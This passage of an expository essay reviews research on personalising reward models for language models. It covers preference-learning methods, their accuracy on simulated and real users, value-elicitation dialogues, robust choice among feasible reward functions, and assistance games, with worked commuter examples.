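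The network's training also has to take into account who made each choice. When Barreto and colleagues learned features without distinguishing between people and then fitted each person's weights to those features, the result was no better than a single reward function for everyone.

### Accuracy with simulated and real people

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) proposed an earlier method, variational preference learning, in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. It summarises a person's past choices as a list of numbers, with a measure of uncertainty, and feeds the summary into a shared reward model. In a test on new choices by simulated users who were already in the training data, it reached 61.5 per cent accuracy. Barreto and colleagues reproduced the test as closely as they could, and their own method reached 61.6 per cent.

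They also tested their method on new users, which is harder. They defined 13 measures of an answer, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and created simulated people who either liked or disliked each one. After seeing ten choices from each of 500 new simulated people, their model correctly predicted about 70 per cent of further choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two language models from 2024, saw the same ten choices and did no better than chance. But the simulated people suited the method well, because they never contradicted themselves and their tastes were weighted sums of features.

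Many later tests have the same limitation. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) uses three common benchmarks for personal reward models. Two construct users who care about particular qualities of an answer, and the third, PersonalLLM, simulates users by combining existing reward models. Success on these benchmarks shows that a method can recover the kind of taste their designers built in.

Results from two 2026 methods allow a comparison between simulated people and real ones. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) treat each person's tastes as uncertain in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) look for starting weights from which the model can quickly fit a person using a few answers, and their training emphasizes people whom the model predicts badly. Besides PersonalLLM,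 the table includes PRISM, a collection of real people's conversations with language models, and a set of choices between summaries of Reddit posts. All figures are for people not in the training data.

| Method | Data | People | One model for everyone | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | PersonalLLM, very diverse tastes | Simulated | 90.5% | 95.1% |
| Lee and colleagues | PRISM | Real | 60.2% | 61.6% |
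| Lee and colleagues | Reddit summaries | Real | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| Cai and colleagues | PRISM | Real | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| Cai and colleagues | Reddit summaries | Real | 68.2% | 69.5% |

Personal weights improved accuracy by 4.6 percentage points for the simulated people but by only 0.7 to 2 points for the real ones. With a newer base model, Cai and colleagues reached 65.2 per cent accuracy on PRISM and 69.8 per cent on the summaries. Most of the other personal methods they tried on PRISM were no better than one model for everyone.

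Lack of data is one likely reason. Cai and colleagues had an average of six conversations for each of their 1,287 PRISM users and held back half of them for testing. Another reason is that people don't always agree with themselves. Suppose someone who sees the same pairs of answers twice makes the same choice 70 per cent of the time. Even if a model had her exact probability of picking each answer, it could predict at most about 82 per cent of her choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on strong preferences because slight ones were so inconsistent in a retest. An accuracy of 65 per cent is hard to interpret unless we know how many of the choices were close.

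An average can also hide people whose choices a model predicts badly. Cai and colleagues report an accuracy of about 38 per cent for the worst-predicted tenth of PRISM users, which is below chance. Some of this is bound to be luck, because the researchers selected these users for their low scores. If every user had made ten test choices and the model had a 65 per cent chance of predicting each one, the worst tenth would still average about 37 per cent. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the reverse of these people's preferences. Testing the same people on a second set of choices would show whether it has.

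Lee and colleagues' method improved the reliability of predicted probabilities more clearly than it improved accuracy. Its predictions are less confident when the features that might matter to a person differ in how strongly they favour an answer. If two equally weighted features both favour an answer by 2 points, the predicted chance that the person picks it is 88 per cent. If one favours it by 4 points and the other is neutral, the average is the same, but the predicted chance drops to 78 per cent. On PRISM, the typical gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. Reliable probabilities can be used to decide when a system should ask the person instead of guessing.

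### Do people prefer the personalised answers?

A model that predicts choices well may still lead to poor answers when a system optimises its reward. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore asked 28 volunteers to judge the answers. Each volunteer first made 15 choices, which the system used to estimate that person's weights. They then made 15 more, each between a standard GPT-4o answer and a version adapted to those weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

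This is better evidence of a practical benefit than a small gain in accuracy, particularly because the features came from simulated users with simple tastes, such as preferring long or short answers. But the volunteers compared the adapted answers only with standard ones, not with answers adapted to somebody else, so part of the benefit could come from changes that most people would like. They also judged the answers on first reading, when a person may prefer an answer that flatters her even if she later wishes it hadn't.

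Shenfeld and colleagues also compared their method with instructions that PRISM participants had written for a language model. Answers that followed these instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9 per cent of the time, compared with 76.7 per cent for answers based on personal weights after five choices and 80.2 per cent after ten. People may reveal more about what they want by choosing than by describing it, but in this comparison language models simulated the users and judged the answers.

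A model can score well on a personal benchmark by recognising answers that are good in general. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is built from lists of what individual users wanted from an answer to their question. For each user, a language model wrote one answer that met the list and one that deliberately avoided it. The best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the answer that met the list in up to 75.9 per cent of cases without any information about the user, though it had written both sets of answers, which might have given it an advantage. The researchers put the high score down to overlap between personal wishes and what people like in general. Human raters also found the answers that avoided the lists less helpful, scoring them 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, against 4.9 to 5.0 for the others. Models trained for personalisation stayed below 68 per cent, but the data had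 only one question per user, which suits those methods badly.

### Talking a value through

A user whose concern isn't among the features could tell the system about it in words, if she could say what it was. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, developed a dialogue that helps people work out what they mean by a value such as respect. In one of their studies, a simulated farmer picks apples on a grid that contains its own orchard and three neighbours' orchards. The dialogue has four steps:

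1. Software groups more than 1,000 trajectories by similarity and shows the user a typical one from each group. She explains in one to three sentences whether the farmer acted respectfully.
2. A language model guesses what her judgements depend on, perhaps whether the farmer stays in its own orchard. It also suggests other things to consider, such as whether the farmer picks up rubbish or steals apples.
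3. She corrects the guess and can revise her earlier explanations.
4. The system asks about the trajectories it is least certain about.

A language model then uses the user's explanations to judge new trajectories, and its judgements serve as the reward function. The user needs no technical knowledge and can add a consideration that nobody had anticipated.

Twenty-one people used the system to define respectful behaviour, and nine used it to define ethical decision-making for self-driving cars. Their definitions varied widely in both studies. Blair and colleagues report that the resulting reward models captured each person's definition significantly more accurately than the comparison systems did. Thirty people are enough to show that the approach can work, but too few to estimate how often it would fail.

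The suggestions in the second step might also change the definition the researchers are trying to record. Someone who had never thought about rubbish may include it in their definition because the system mentioned it. In support of reflection, Blair and colleagues cite studies in which it made doctors' diagnoses and consumers' reports of their preferences more accurate. The medical studies give weaker support than they seem to, because a diagnosis is right or wrong whatever the doctor thinks, while a person may have no definition of respect until they have thought about it.

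Agreement between the reward model and the person's later judgements can't show whether the dialogue helped to create her definition, because a suggestion she has accepted will affect both the model and the judgements. A better test would give different suggestions to two randomly chosen groups and ask everyone for new judgements a week later. If the groups' definitions differed systematically, the dialogue would have helped to create them. That might be acceptable to someone who wanted help making up her mind.

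### Learning how much a person cares about each value

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine named values with personal weights. They start with a list of values that matter in some setting and use one reward function for each. A person's *value system* is the set of weights with which she combines them:

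overall reward = w₁ · (reward for value 1) + w₂ · (reward for value 2) + …

Their algorithms use comparisons and demonstrations to learn the weights and also what each value means in the setting, which they call its *grounding*. For example, the algorithms might learn how much safety matters to a particular driver and which features of a road make a route safe. Because each part of the reward function belongs to a named value, people can discuss and correct the result more easily than they could with features that a network had learned.

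Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated firefighting and on route choices in a network based on Shanghai's roads. The grounding was especially hard to learn in the firefighting simulation. In the road network, the difficulty came from correlated values. If the quickest route is nearly always the cheapest too, it is hard to tell from a driver's choices whether she cares more about time or money.

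Even accurate weights would describe only how she trades these values off in her choices. If she drives faster than she thinks she should, the method may give safety a low weight, and the developers still have to decide whether to treat that as her value or her mistake. The list of values also comes from outside the method, so the system can't give weight to a value that nobody has listed.

### Choosing what is least bad

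All these methods end with a best estimate of the person's reward function. A system could instead keep every reward function that fits the evidence and look for an action that would be tolerable under all of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general framework for this. It starts from the feasible set, which each further demonstration or comparison can shrink. The framework then requires a statement of what the reward function is for, and a measure L(r, x) of how much is lost by choosing x if r is the true reward function. The robust choice is the x that minimises

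max over r in the feasible set of L(r, x).

Suppose the evidence about the commuter leaves open whether a dollar is worth one, two or three minutes to her. Besides the bus and the taxi, she can now take a shared van. The table shows how much less value each option has than the best one, measured in minutes.

| A dollar is worth | Bus (45 min, $3) | Taxi (20 min, $15) | Van (34 min, $9) |
|---|---|---|---|
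| 1 minute | 13 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 minutes | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 minutes | 0 | 11 | 7 |
| Worst loss | 13 | 11 | 8 |
| Average loss | 4.7 | 3.7 | 5.7 |

The van is the robust choice because she can lose at most 8 minutes' worth of value by taking it, although it isn't the best option under any of the three reward functions. Lazzati and Metelli note that most existing methods would pick one reward function that fits the evidence and treat it as true. If such a method picked the last of the three, it would book the bus, and she might lose 13 minutes' worth.

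The worst loss also shows whether the evidence is good enough to act on. If the commuter wants to risk no more than 5 minutes' worth of value, none of the options is acceptable yet, and the system has to learn more. It could ask whether she would pay $12 more to save 25 minutes. If she says yes, only the first two possibilities remain, and the taxi loses nothing under either; if she says no, only the third remains, and the bus loses nothing. Either answer, if truthful, reduces the worst loss from 8 to 0.

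In Lazzati and Metelli's example, Alice likes balls, triangles and squares on a road to different degrees, and the system has to estimate how strongly she prefers one way of driving to another. The true figure is 0.39. After six pieces of evidence, the feasible reward functions imply values from −0.62 to 1.02. That range includes zero, so the evidence doesn't show which way of driving Alice prefers. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary feasible reward function could be wrong by as much as 1.64. This was a small simulation, and Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm covers only problems of this type.

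The framework still involves a value judgement, because preparing for the worst case is one of several attitudes to risk. If the three possibilities are equally likely, the van has the highest average loss and the taxi has the lowest. Lazzati and Metelli choose the worst case because they assume nothing is known about which feasible reward function is more probable.

The robust choice can also depend on the unit. To measure the commuter's losses in dollars, we divide each row by the number of minutes that a dollar is worth in that row. The worst losses become $13 for the bus, about $3.67 for the taxi and $8 for the van, so the taxi is now the robust choice. Like Bob's reward functions before and after his conversion, the three reward functions have no natural common scale. Lazzati and Metelli keep all rewards between 0 and 1, which fixes the scale by convention.

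Most importantly, the guarantee holds only if the true reward function is in the feasible set. An engineer can keep the set small by assuming that the commuter rarely makes mistakes, but that assumption may exclude the true function. If the engineer assumes nothing about her mistakes, the set includes the negative of every candidate, and even the robust choice can lose half as much as the worst choice could. A robust system still needs normative assumptions to exclude absurd reward functions, though these can be weaker than the assumptions needed to single out one function.

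### Staying uncertain and asking

An *assistance game* builds a machine's uncertainty about a person's reward function into the problem it has to solve. The best-known version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016. The person and the machine act in the same environment and share the person's reward function, but only she knows what it is. The machine does best by learning from what she says and does while it helps her, so it has a reason to ask questions and to let her stop it.

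The commuter's case shows how strong that reason is. Suppose her app gives each of the three possibilities a probability of one third, and the van is full. Compared with the bus, a taxi would be 13 points better, 1 point better or 11 points worse, so booking one without asking gains 1 point on average. If the app asks first and she answers correctly, she gets the taxi in the first two cases and the bus in the third, for an average gain of (13 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 4.7 points. Asking therefore adds about 3.7 minutes' worth of value, and the app should ask whenever the interruption takes away less than that.

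This advantage depends on the machine's estimate of how reliable she is. If she answers wrongly with probability e, asking gains (14 − 25e)/3 points on average. When e is above 0.44, this is less than the 1 point that the app can get by booking the taxi on its own. An app that misclassified her hesitation between two options as carelessness might therefore stop asking her. The machine also has no reason to ask once it is certain of her reward function, even if it is certain of the wrong one. Developers can delay this by including more possible reward functions and more kinds of mistake in the model, but each addition increases the number of answers the machine needs from her.

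In an assistance game, what the machine has learned also remains implicit in its behavior. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues count this as a drawback because nobody can inspect the meaning the machine has learned for a particular value. Users will find it hard to correct an assistant if they can't see what it has learned about them.

The game also usually assumes that the person has one fixed reward function, which her answers reveal. If the lunch app asked the woman in March whether to keep following her January instruction, it would learn only what she wants in March.
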